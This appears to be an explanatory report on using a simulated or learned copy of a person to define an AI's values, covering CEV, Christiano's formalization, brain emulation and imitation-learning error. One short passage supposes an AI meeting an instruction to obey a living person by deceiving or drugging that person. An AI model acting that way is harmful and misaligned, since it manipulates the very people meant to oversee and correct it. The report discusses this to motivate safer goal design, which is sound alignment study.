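# Would a copied or simulated person behave like the original when used to define an AI's values?

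## What it means to let a copied person define an AI's values

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people would want them to pursue. Designers define the AI's goal by a procedure for finding out what is valuable, rather than by a list of values. The usual example, given in the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, is whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In some versions the agent is a particular human, and the goal is whatever that person would conclude after very long thought.

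No living person can think for centuries, and a programmer cannot put a living person into a definition. These versions therefore use a copy, either a simulation of the person's brain or a statistical model of what the person says and does. The biological person is the original. The copy serves as the value proxy, meaning its judgements determine what the AI should pursue. The approach depends on whether the copy would judge as the original would in circumstances the original has never been in.

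### Why go through a person at all

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* points out that human values are complex and difficult to specify. A list written today would also contain today's mistakes. Philosophers still disagree about which ethical theory is right, so most of them must be wrong, and people in earlier centuries defended slavery as confidently as anyone now opposes it. A very capable AI that held to such a list might make its errors permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devotes a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far exceed human abilities, to the alternative, which he named "indirect normativity". Designers would specify only what a good choice of values has to satisfy and leave part of the work of choosing to the machine.

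*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay on Bostrom's book, objects that this only postpones the difficulty, because philosophers disagree about the method of ethics at least as much as about its results. The objection is serious for anyone who tries to write down the method. It is weaker against a scheme that also leaves the choice of method to a person, although somebody must still choose that person and the conditions in which they think.

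The best-known early proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision, but he would choose box B if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls that choice his volition. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. Under CEV, the AI should do what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further in one another's company. It should act where those extrapolated wishes broadly agree and hold back where they conflict or where it cannot predict them. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves CEV for an extremely advanced AI whose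 makers are extremely confident that they can align it.

For each person, Yudkowsky would have the AI start from a readout of the brain's state or an approximate model of the mind. The AI then does "something complicated" to produce an account of what the person would want. He left this step unspecified and acknowledged the danger of doing so. He remarks that one could give the same name to a process that imagines replacing a person, Fred, with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

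### Christiano's formalization

Eight years later, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a definite procedure for that middle step. He claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet precisely specified a goal that met what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning a goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He did not think he had an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

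Experimenters first choose a person and record a large amount of data about what the person sees and hears, what they then say and do, and perhaps their brain activity.

A model has to come out of this record, and very many programs would reproduce any finite record, including one that stores it word for word and behaves at random afterwards. Christiano's way of choosing among them is simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them, and the scheme takes the shortest program that turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. In symbols, if the inputs are x₁, …, xₙ and the outputs y₁, …, yₙ, the copy is the program M of least length for which M(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Real people do not answer in the same way every time, so a more realistic version would let M give probabilities and would minimise

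length of M − log₂ (probability that M gives to the recorded outputs).

The second term is the number of bits it takes to write down whatever M failed to predict. This term is large for a short, vague program, while a program that memorises the record is itself long. The hope is that, with enough data, the shortest way to account for all of it is to reproduce the process in the brain that generated it. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on value learning, describes the result as a virtual human, the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real one. However, Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already noted that the best short description might describe a whole universe and so isolate nothing about the person in it.

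The designers also define the model's environment mathematically. It could be a quiet room with a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited memory and speed. There, the person can read, run experiments, and start more copies of themselves to share or check the work. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* imagines them spending centuries on the nature of the good.

At the end the person returns a utility function U, which gives every possible world a number for how good it is. If E is the environment, U = M(E). The AI's task is to choose the action with the highest expected U. Christiano summarises the idea in *Indirect decision theory* by saying that the utility of a world is how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

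Nobody could run M in E, since no real computer has unlimited memory and speed, but nobody needs to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is exactly defined, though no one will ever count the primes. The prime number theorem still implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. An AI would likewise have to estimate U from what it knew of people. Its first estimates would be crude, but even a crude one could rule out that a thoughtful person with centuries to consider the matter would give the highest score to a world of universal agony. The AI could act on that much while it learned more.

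A goal of this form also has an advantage over an instruction to do whatever a certain living person says. An AI could satisfy that instruction by deceiving or drugging the person, but it cannot change what a mathematically defined program returns in a mathematically defined room, because the output is a mathematical fact. However, if the person in the room decides to simulate the outer AI in order to study it, the AI's behaviour influences the answer.

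The scheme combines two ideas, and either can be used without the other. The first is to specify a person through a record of their behaviour. The second is to extrapolate that person's values by letting them actually think, in good conditions, and accepting what they decide. A brain scan could replace the record without changing the rest of the scheme. Other versions change the setting in which the person thinks. Christiano reformulated the scheme in 2021, and *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Leake and Persson, gives the mathematics of a related plan called question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), in which the AI's goal depends on the answer a real person would have given if they had received a different question. At the outset, that hypothetical person differs from the real one only in the question they received.

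Yudkowsky's paper raised an objection that applies to the room eight years before Christiano proposed it. Yudkowsky writes that a model of what humanity would want should not extrapolate the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell", because people develop through dealings with others and some of the forces that make them kinder are social. A defender of Christiano can answer that the person in the room has enough computing power to simulate a whole society and consult it. But the person decides whom to consult, and how far to trust them, while still alone, and if the only company is further copies of the same person, everyone in the discussion has the same blind spots. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers CEV partly because it includes more people and because choosing a single human brain to settle the future would be extremely controversial.

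### Two kinds of copy

A brain emulation is a program that copies the workings of one scanned brain closely enough that it should behave as that brain does. A learned model of a person is a statistical model fitted to records of what the person has said and done. Its internal workings don't need to resemble the brain's, as long as its outputs fit the records.

Suppose the original has never lost anyone close to them. A good emulation still includes the parts of the brain that would produce grief. A learned model has no example of this person grieving, so it must guess, perhaps from how other people of the same age and temperament have written about their losses, and it may guess wrong.

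Christiano's model falls between these two types. Its makers would specify it from records, as they would a learned model, hoping that the simplicity rule picks out something that amounts to an emulation. Whether a sufficiently rich record could make this happen is an open question. The distinction affects the reasons for trusting the definition of U more than it affects the definition itself. Confidence in an emulation depends on the scan and on the science of how brains work, while confidence in a learned model depends on how far past behaviour constrains behaviour in a situation unlike any in the record.

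### Copying error and situation effect

Suppose a copy reflects for centuries and then gives an answer that astonishes everyone who knew the original. The copy may be inaccurate, or it may be perfect and the original would have astonished them too after centuries under the same conditions. Better copying helps only in the first case.

The following notation, introduced for this report, keeps these apart. The figures used with it are invented. Let a situation s include everything that reaches the person, including what they see and hear, what they believe about themselves (such as that they are a copy), how long they have been at the task and how much depends on it. Let H(s) be the probability distribution of the original's answers in situation s, and M(s) the distribution of the copy's. The ordinary situation, s₀, is the one in which others observed the original and judged them trustworthy.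 The proxy situation, s₁, is the one in which the copy gives its judgement.

To measure how far apart two distributions are, add up the differences in probability over all the possible answers and halve the sum. The result, d, is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. This distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct way), and so

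d(M(s₁), H(s₀)) ≤ d(M(s₁), H(s₁)) + d(H(s₁), H(s₀)).

On the right, d(M(s₁), H(s₁)) is the copying error, the difference between the copy and the original in the same situation. The remaining term, d(H(s₁), H(s₀)), is the situation effect, the difference the change of situation would make to the original.

Take a question about how to divide resources between people now living and people not yet born, with three possible answers.

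| | Equal shares | Favour the future | Decline to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary situation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Original, proxy situation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Copy A, proxy situation | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Copy B, proxy situation | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The situation effect is half of (0.20 + 0.20 + 0), or 0.20, so even a flawless copy's answers would be 0.20 away from the original's everyday answers. Copy A's copying error is half of (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10), or 0.10. By the inequality, Copy A's answers can be at most 0.30 away from the original's everyday answers, and the actual distance is 0.25.

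Copy B is more troubling than Copy A. Its answers differ by only 0.05 from what the original says in ordinary life, so a friend who compared them would be reassured. But its copying error is 0.15, larger than Copy A's. The original's answers would have changed in the new situation, and Copy B's error nearly cancels that change, though on another question it might add to it.

The inequality leaves out d(M(s₀), H(s₀)), the gap between copy and original in ordinary life, which is by far the easiest gap to measure. A copy could pass every interview with the original's family and still have a copying error of any size in the room. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem distributional shift, a change between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it now encounters. It affects people too, and the situation effect is the human part of the problem. Neither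 the copying error nor the situation effect is easy to observe directly, because both depend on H(s₁), which describes a biological person in circumstances that no biological person could live through. Experimenters can only approximate those circumstances, for example with shorter periods of isolation or smaller amounts of power.

It is not always obvious whether a defect is a copying error or a change in the person's situation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* takes hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which suggests that the model should leave hunger out. But the capacity to be hungry and to suffer also seems to ground the empathy behind people's ethical beliefs, which suggests that the model should include it. If the modellers remove the mechanism of hunger, they introduce a copying error. If they keep it but ensure that the simulated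 person has always just eaten, they change the situation. Either way, they make an ethical decision while doing what looks like engineering. The essay argues that Christiano's proposal is full of such decisions, including how long the simulation should run.

The distance d also gives all answers equal weight. A copy that differs from the original by 0.01 may be worse than one that differs by 0.20, if the 0.01 is the probability of a catastrophic answer. The same essay gives another reason to fear small errors, Goodhart's law, which is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A powerful AI that maximises a utility function close to the right one could still produce a very different world from the one intended. However, reflection may converge. If the right values are so salient that almost any careful thinker would reach them given time, then a somewhat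 inaccurate copy would reach them too, despite its early errors. The essay's view is that this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. That seems right, since convergence is more plausible among thinkers who share a method than among thinkers whom loneliness or a modelling mistake has altered in different ways.

### Changes the original would want

The original's everyday answers have been the standard of comparison so far, but matching them exactly is the wrong goal. Anyone who wanted the original's present opinions could ask for them. The designers give the copy the room and the centuries to let it get further than the original has, so they intend part of the situation effect. When Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for the other box, his changed answer is not an error.

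A workable standard is to count a difference between the copy's answer and the original's as a failure only if the original would reject it after seeing how it arose. An example from Yudkowsky shows why it matters how the difference arose. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Suppose Fred actually hates Steve and made up that reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. The calmer Fred disagrees with the present one because of a change that the present Fred's own principles favour.

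The same reasoning can count against a copy. Suppose a copy spends years alone, comes to think that human company is worth very little, and offers an argument for that view. The original might find no flaw in the argument but still reject the conclusion after learning that isolation had eroded the copy's affection for people. The original might reluctantly accept the same view if the copy had reached it by reading widely and talking with many others.

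Let R be the distribution of answers the original would give after all the changes they would endorse and no others. Suppose that R is 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for the question about resources. The proxy situation moves the original by 0.20, of which 0.15 is the wanted change from H(s₀) to R and 0.05 is the unwanted change from R to H(s₁). The distance between the copy and R is what matters for the AI's goal. It is 0.10 for both Copy A and Copy B, even though Copy B sounds much more like the original as people knew them.

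The standard has its own weaknesses. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their distance from the present person. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained, while at medium distance they would need extended education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. But extended education changes the person judging, and a skilful enough teacher might win the original's approval for almost anything, so "on seeing how it arose" has to mean an honest account of the causes, not persuasion. The original may also reject a change because of the prejudice that reflection was supposed to correct. It helps if the original judges the kind of process, such as learning facts or growing lonely, before hearing the result, but people often cannot say in advance which influences they would trust.

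The present person would find the conclusions of a very distant future self incomprehensible, so the standard cannot be used to judge them. For such cases, Yudkowsky proposes treating warnings differently from commands. He imagines that our distant future selves would very probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive could understand. He says this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

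## What a brain emulation would and would not guarantee

A brain emulation is a better stand-in for a person than a learned model is, because its makers copy the brain itself. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which drew on a 2007 Oxford workshop, describes how someone might build one. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

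*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this distinction with a childhood memory missing from someone's diary. A language model trained on the diary would most likely make up the memory, while an emulation would retrieve the real one or report that it had none.

### From a brain to a program

The first step is to scan a dead brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less. This scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can later ask the original person a new question and compare their answer with the emulation's.

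Software then has to turn the images into a list of parts. It corrects distortions, traces the branches of every neuron, and finds the synapses, which are the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It must also set the parameters of each part, such as how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. This is harder, because electron microscope images show the shapes of cells well but reveal little of their chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom leave open how much of a neuron's behaviour anyone could infer from its shape.

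Finally, a program updates the state of every part from moment to moment. It exchanges signals with a simulated body, which turns the brain's commands into movements and sends back sensations. The body is in simulated surroundings, which in Christiano's scheme would be the quiet room and its terminal.

Emulating a brain does not require knowing how it arrives at a moral judgement. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, compares emulation to modelling a swarm of gnats. A programmer who knows how one gnat flies and reacts to its neighbours can put thousands of model gnats together, and the movement of the swarm should follow. For brains, this depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the finer workings stop affecting behaviour, just as the logic of a computer does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. If brains have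 no such level, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants expected to find it somewhere between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell.

How much detail an emulation needs also depends on how long it has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation could probably ignore the growth of new neurons if it only had to be faithful for a few days. But neurons grow and retract branches over months, which probably matters for learning. A copy that reflects for centuries needs all of these slow processes, though a copy without them might still do well in an interview that lasts an afternoon.

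### Why an exact copy would act as the original would

The case for trusting an emulation is a short argument, which Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions make easy to write down. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at moment t, and I(t) everything that reaches it from outside. A rule f gives the next state and a rule g gives the behaviour:

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Suppose the emulation starts in the matching state and follows the same two rules. If it receives the same input as the brain, its state and behaviour will match the brain's at every step. If the brain is partly random, the probabilities will match, but individual outcomes may differ.

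This argument holds for any inputs, so M(s) = H(s) for every situation s, including those the original never met. The copying error, d(M(s₁), H(s₁)), is therefore zero in the proxy situation, where the designers need it to be zero. Comparing behaviour could establish a match only in the situations that somebody had tried.

The situation effect, d(H(s₁), H(s₀)), does not depend on the copy, so better copying cannot reduce it. A perfect emulation would show the full effect. For example, if ten years alone would make the original bitter, an accurate copy would also become bitter after ten years alone.

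The argument also assumes the same input, which includes hormones, nutrients and signals from the spinal cord as well as the words on the terminal. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some learned control of the body resides in the spinal cord, so an emulation with a generic cord might spend months of subjective time learning to move, with its simulated body essentially paralysed. They don't think this would threaten the person's identity. It is more worrying for a value proxy, because someone who wakes up paralysed is in a situation that nobody intended, even if every neuron in the brain is emulated correctly.

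Assuming an exact match also means assuming more than the builders of an emulation would require for success. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an "individual brain emulation" is that its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. It should also keep most of the person's memories and skills. A copy could meet that standard and still disagree with the original about how to treat future generations.

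### Whether the wiring is enough

Much of the optimism about emulation comes from progress in mapping the connectome, the diagram of which neurons connect to which. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that a copy of the connectome would leave out much of a person's psychology. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals act as neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond to signals and can switch whole circuits on or off. The connectome doesn't include these chemicals or hormones such as testosterone and cortisol. A drug can make someone calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing a single connection. Mandelbaum asks whether a copy of your connectome could duplicate you if it were "a sickly sloth" while you were full of energy and ideas.

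Evidence from the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, supports him. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

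This is a strong objection to copying the wiring alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed that. They call it "probably crucial" to model every effect of the neuromodulators, and they rate even undiscovered ones as very likely to be needed. Mandelbaum's argument mainly challenges the feasibility of their plan. The finer the relevant detail, the more a scan has to capture, and if single molecules matter, he thinks the project is hopeless even in the medium to long term.

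Leaving out brain chemistry is worse when an emulation is used to define an AI's values than in most other uses. A copy with the right wiring but the wrong chemistry might remember the original's opinions and argue for them in the original's style. But it would probably get mood and motivation wrong, such as how much another person's suffering troubles it or how soon it loses patience with a hard question.

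Mandelbaum also considers a more radical possibility, the biological theory of consciousness, on which only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences. He does not claim that the theory is true, but argues that if it is, emulations might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires, they might not have beliefs either. They would be able to calculate, but nobody would know how to motivate them.

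That could not happen to a copy that satisfied the argument from exact matching. If the original's feelings affect what the original says, then a copy that lacks those effects does not follow the same rules and is not an emulation in the required sense. If they don't, the copy will give the same answers without them. The biological theory may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat emulations. It is a reason to doubt their accuracy only if consciousness affects behaviour in some way that a program cannot reproduce, and Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume there is no such effect.

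### Noise and divergence

Shores accepts most of Sandberg and Bostrom's picture of the mind but argues that even a perfect replica of a person would diverge from the original over time. Part of the argument is that many quantities in the brain, such as the interval between two nerve impulses, vary continuously, while a digital computer stores numbers with limited digits and so leaves gaps between neighbouring values.

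Sandberg and Bostrom answer that the gaps only need to be smaller than the brain's own noise. Each extra bit in a stored number improves the ratio of signal to rounding error by about 6 decibels. In recordings of electrical activity in brain tissue, the signals are around a millivolt and the background noise is tens of microvolts, a ratio of at most about 100, or 40 decibels. Seven bits would be enough to match that, and ordinary computers use 32 or 64. Shores replies that noise is useful, and cites research from 1991 in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn better than digital noise did. That is a reason to include noise in the emulation, but it doesn't show that a brain could tell continuous noise from digital noise with extremely small steps.

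Shores also argues from the kind of noise in the brain, citing findings that it is "1/f noise", in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, so a small disturbance can have effects for a long time. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness, where extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve would allow, and Shores concludes that it may be hard to emulate. However, a process can have a 1/f pattern while its values still follow a bell curve, and programmers can generate noise of that kind. The signals in a brain also cannot be arbitrarily extreme, because a neuron can fire only so fast.

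Shores is right that copies will diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that an emulation may behave differently from the original because of noise or chaos, and they mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. They require the emulation to stay within the range of what the original might have done with the same noise. Shores illustrates the point with a slot machine. A replica that gave the same results as the original on every pull would lose the unpredictability that made it a slot machine, so a better copy would produce its own results with the same odds.

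The same standard suits a value proxy. H(s) and M(s) are probability distributions, so two runs can give different answers even without a copying error. In the example about dividing resources, the original in the proxy situation gives the three possible answers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Two independent runs of a flawless copy would agree with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. They would disagree 58% of the time, as would two runs of the biological person.

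Many such differences are harmless, as when one run reads history in the first month, the other reads economics, and they express their conclusions in different words. A more serious problem arises if small accidents early on lead to different values after a few centuries, so that one run comes to care about animals and the other does not. Better copying would not help, because the original person could also have ended up with either set of values. The mistake would be assuming that a person's reflection can lead to only one set of values. If the designers let one run decide, they would leave the AI's goal partly to chance. They could instead define the goal by many runs and have the AI act only where most of them agree, as CEV does with the wishes of different people. This would protect against chance differences between runs, but not against an error that all the runs share.

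### How much small errors matter

No real scan would be perfect, and *Human Minds are Fragile*, a forum post that discusses both Christiano's scheme and CEV, claims that even a slight error could do a great deal of harm. A small dose of LSD can persuade people that they can fly. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can make someone's moral judgements coldly utilitarian, and the post also links damage to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, with violent crime. If such small physical changes can transform a person's morals, specifying a human mind may be as hard as specifying human values, the problem the scheme was supposed to avoid.

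Several readers thought the post exaggerated. One pointed out that even if many killers have damaged amygdalas, most people with damaged amygdalas may not become killers. Another wrote that scientists still predict the effects of brain injuries on individuals very poorly. Sandberg and Bostrom mention people who nearly drowned in icy water and whose brain activity stopped for a time, but who recovered as themselves. These cases suggest that a scan can miss the brain's momentary activity and lose little more than the most recent memories, but they are less reassuring about errors in the brain's lasting structure.

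Christiano replied in a comment on the post that fragility makes a person easier to specify. If a slight error in the model causes large changes in behaviour, the model will make bad predictions, and observations of the real person will soon rule it out.

Suppose an accurate model gives a probability of 0.9 to what the person did on some occasion, and a flawed model gives it 0.3. Under his scoring rule, the flawed model needs log₂(0.9/0.3), or about 1.6, extra bits to account for that occasion. After a hundred similar occasions it is 158 bits behind, and it can score better overall only if its program is shorter by more than that. If the flaw never shows in the record, there is no penalty. A situation that comes up on average once in 10,000 moments has a 37% chance of being absent from a record of 10,000 moments, and no record will include centuries of solitary reflection.

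The reply works well against the post's own examples, since a model of someone permanently on LSD would fail within minutes. It works less directly for a trait that shows only in rare situations, such as how the person would use absolute power. Whether ordinary observations can constrain such a trait depends on how the model is built. A brain, like a good emulation of one, uses the same parts in everyday life and in extraordinary circumstances. An amygdala with the wrong settings would presumably distort thousands of ordinary reactions long before it affected a decision about the future of humanity. We can't assume the same of a program with a different internal structure. One commenter in *Superintelligence 22*, an online discussion of emulations, would be much less comfortable running such a program, even if it had matched the person's behaviour so far, because its behaviour seems far less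 predictable once its surroundings change.

Christiano's rule of preferring short programs gives some protection here. An instruction to behave strangely after ten years alone would make the program longer, so the rule would exclude it. But the rule would also exclude a real peculiarity of the original person if describing it took extra bits and it never appeared in the record.

In the same comment, Christiano adds that the copy does not need to contain the right values fully worked out. The goal could be to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes, and a slightly inaccurate copy might convey that goal well enough. This is persuasive if the AI asks living people, but if all the asking happens inside a hypothetical simulation, the people who answer are copies too, and their accuracy matters as much as before.

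### How far emulation has progressed

An emulation requires a scan that captures everything relevant. As of 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had made such a scan of any animal.

| | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, in about ten datasets | About half of the neurons | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
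| Fruit fly, adult | Complete for a male and a female brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Circuit activity in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Control of eye position, turning with a moving scene |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, 1% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
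| Human | About 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in patients | Simplified runs near human scale, to test computers |

In the human sample, researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each impulse. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, it is plausible that this will change within a few years for animals with fewer than a million neurons. Most existing models leave out neuromodulation, so Mandelbaum's objection fully applies to them.

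Research on the worm shows how much work remains after the wiring is known. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and nearly forty years later the best models can make a simulated worm crawl in a realistic zigzag. Simeon and colleagues, whose work the report describes, trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They trained on the first half of each recording and tested on the second, so the test data mostly resembled the training data. A value proxy would need to be accurate for far longer than 20 seconds, and in conditions unlike any in its data.

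These models also do not copy individuals. The 1986 diagram combined tissue from several worms, and researchers still only exceptionally rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers the training. That would be a modest first test of whether anything specific to the individual survives the process, but the field does not yet have an emulation to test.

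Cost is another obstacle. The price of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse's connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Software is now taking over much of that correction, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has cut the cost of correcting a cubic millimetre of tissue to about the cost of imaging it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". Until then, anyone who wants a stand-in for a particular person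 will have to build it from records of what that person has said and done.

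## Why a learned model can depart from the person it imitates

Engineers build a learned model from recordings of what a person saw and did. They train a program to predict each action from what came before it, then let the program act on its own predictions. Researchers call this imitation learning, with the person as the demonstrator and the program as the imitator.

Training reduces the average error over the recorded situations. Let p(s) be the share of the records that come from situation s. The average error is

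ε = Σ p(s) × d(M(s), H(s)),

where d(M(s), H(s)) is the distance between the imitator's answers and the person's. No single term in the sum can exceed the total, so in any one situation

d(M(s), H(s)) ≤ ε / p(s).

If ε is 0.001 and a situation accounts for one record in a hundred, the copying error there is at most 0.1. If it accounts for one record in a thousand, the limit is 1, which is no constraint because d can never be larger than 1. The proxy situation never appears in the records, so ε places no limit on the error there.

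Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution" if we know only that it was trained to predict. They think large language models plausibly work by inferring which hidden facts about the world would best explain the text so far. Suppose such a model knows little about Evan Hubinger and then learns that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that he went home to his family, which is a sensible guess for a typical person but wrong for him, because he grew up in the Bay Area.

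### How small errors add up

An imitator's actions affect what happens to it next, so one mistake can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly these mistakes can add up.

Suppose a task has T steps and a wrong action costs at most 1. Let ε now be the imitator's average chance of error per step in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Until its first mistake, the imitator stays in those situations, so its chance of making a mistake at some point is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be somewhere the demonstrator never went. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, and there are at most T of them. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

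Tε × T = T²ε.

If ε is 0.0001 and T is 1,000, the bound is 100. The average would reach this if one run in ten went wrong from the first step and the rest were flawless. If the risk were spread evenly over the steps, the worst case would be about 50, but it would still grow with the square of T as long as errors remained rare.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training the program always sees the correct previous item, but afterward it sees its own output, so an error persists until a second error cancels it. If the program makes 1 error in 10,000 predictions during training, the paper's formula gives about 47 mistakes in 1,000 steps afterward, compared with the 0.1 that the training error rate would suggest.

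Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator act and then has the demonstrator label the situations it reached with the right actions. The engineers retrain the imitator on all the data collected so far. In one test, the imitator learned to steer a car in a racing game from a human player. A good driver's records contain few views from the edge of the track, but when the imitator drifts there, the player can label what it sees with the correct steering.

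With this kind of help the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 0.1. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and then asking for help does not improve the bound.

The original cannot give this help inside a hypothetical proxy situation. The designers cannot have the original spend fifty years reflecting in Christiano's quiet room and then ask what they think next. They could show the original a transcript, but the original would be responding to an account of those years without having lived through them.

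A value proxy has one advantage over a driver, because only its final answer counts. The chance that the imitator has left the demonstrator's path by the end is at most Tε, with no second factor of T. But at one step a minute and an error rate of 0.0001, this limit reaches 1 after 10,000 minutes, or about a week. The calculation is also optimistic, because it takes ε from records of someone doing the same task. Nobody has recorded a person reflecting in the quiet room, so the designers would not know ε even for the first step.

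Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that errors don't always compound this badly. They score the imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the demonstrator's actions, as Christiano's rule also does. The imitator's shortfall relative to the demonstrator grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator follows one rule throughout, that rule always gives the same action in the same situation, and the candidate models include it. Asking the demonstrator for help doesn't improve on this in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator did not do relatively worse on longer tasks.

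People are less consistent than a deterministic demonstrator. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the demonstrator's choices are partly random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Their guarantees also require complete demonstrations of the task. For a deterministic demonstrator, the limit on how much worse the imitator can do than the demonstrator is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. There are no demonstrations of centuries of solitary reflection, so the guarantees set no limit for that task.

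### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The earlier guarantees assume a task that restarts, such as driving with a new car after every crash. But a person who thinks for centuries cannot restart. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed for tasks that never restart.

The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight, a number for how plausible the model is before any evidence. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weights of the models that predicted the action well and lowers the others. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to that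 action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action.

For the question about dividing resources in the first section, suppose two models remain. One gives the three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the other gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The imitator would give each answer with the lower of its two probabilities. These are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, which add up to 0.90, so it would ask the demonstrator the remaining 10% of the time. If any remaining model gave an answer a probability of zero, the imitator would never give that answer on its own.

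Cohen and colleagues tried this on an invented travel agent who picks restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

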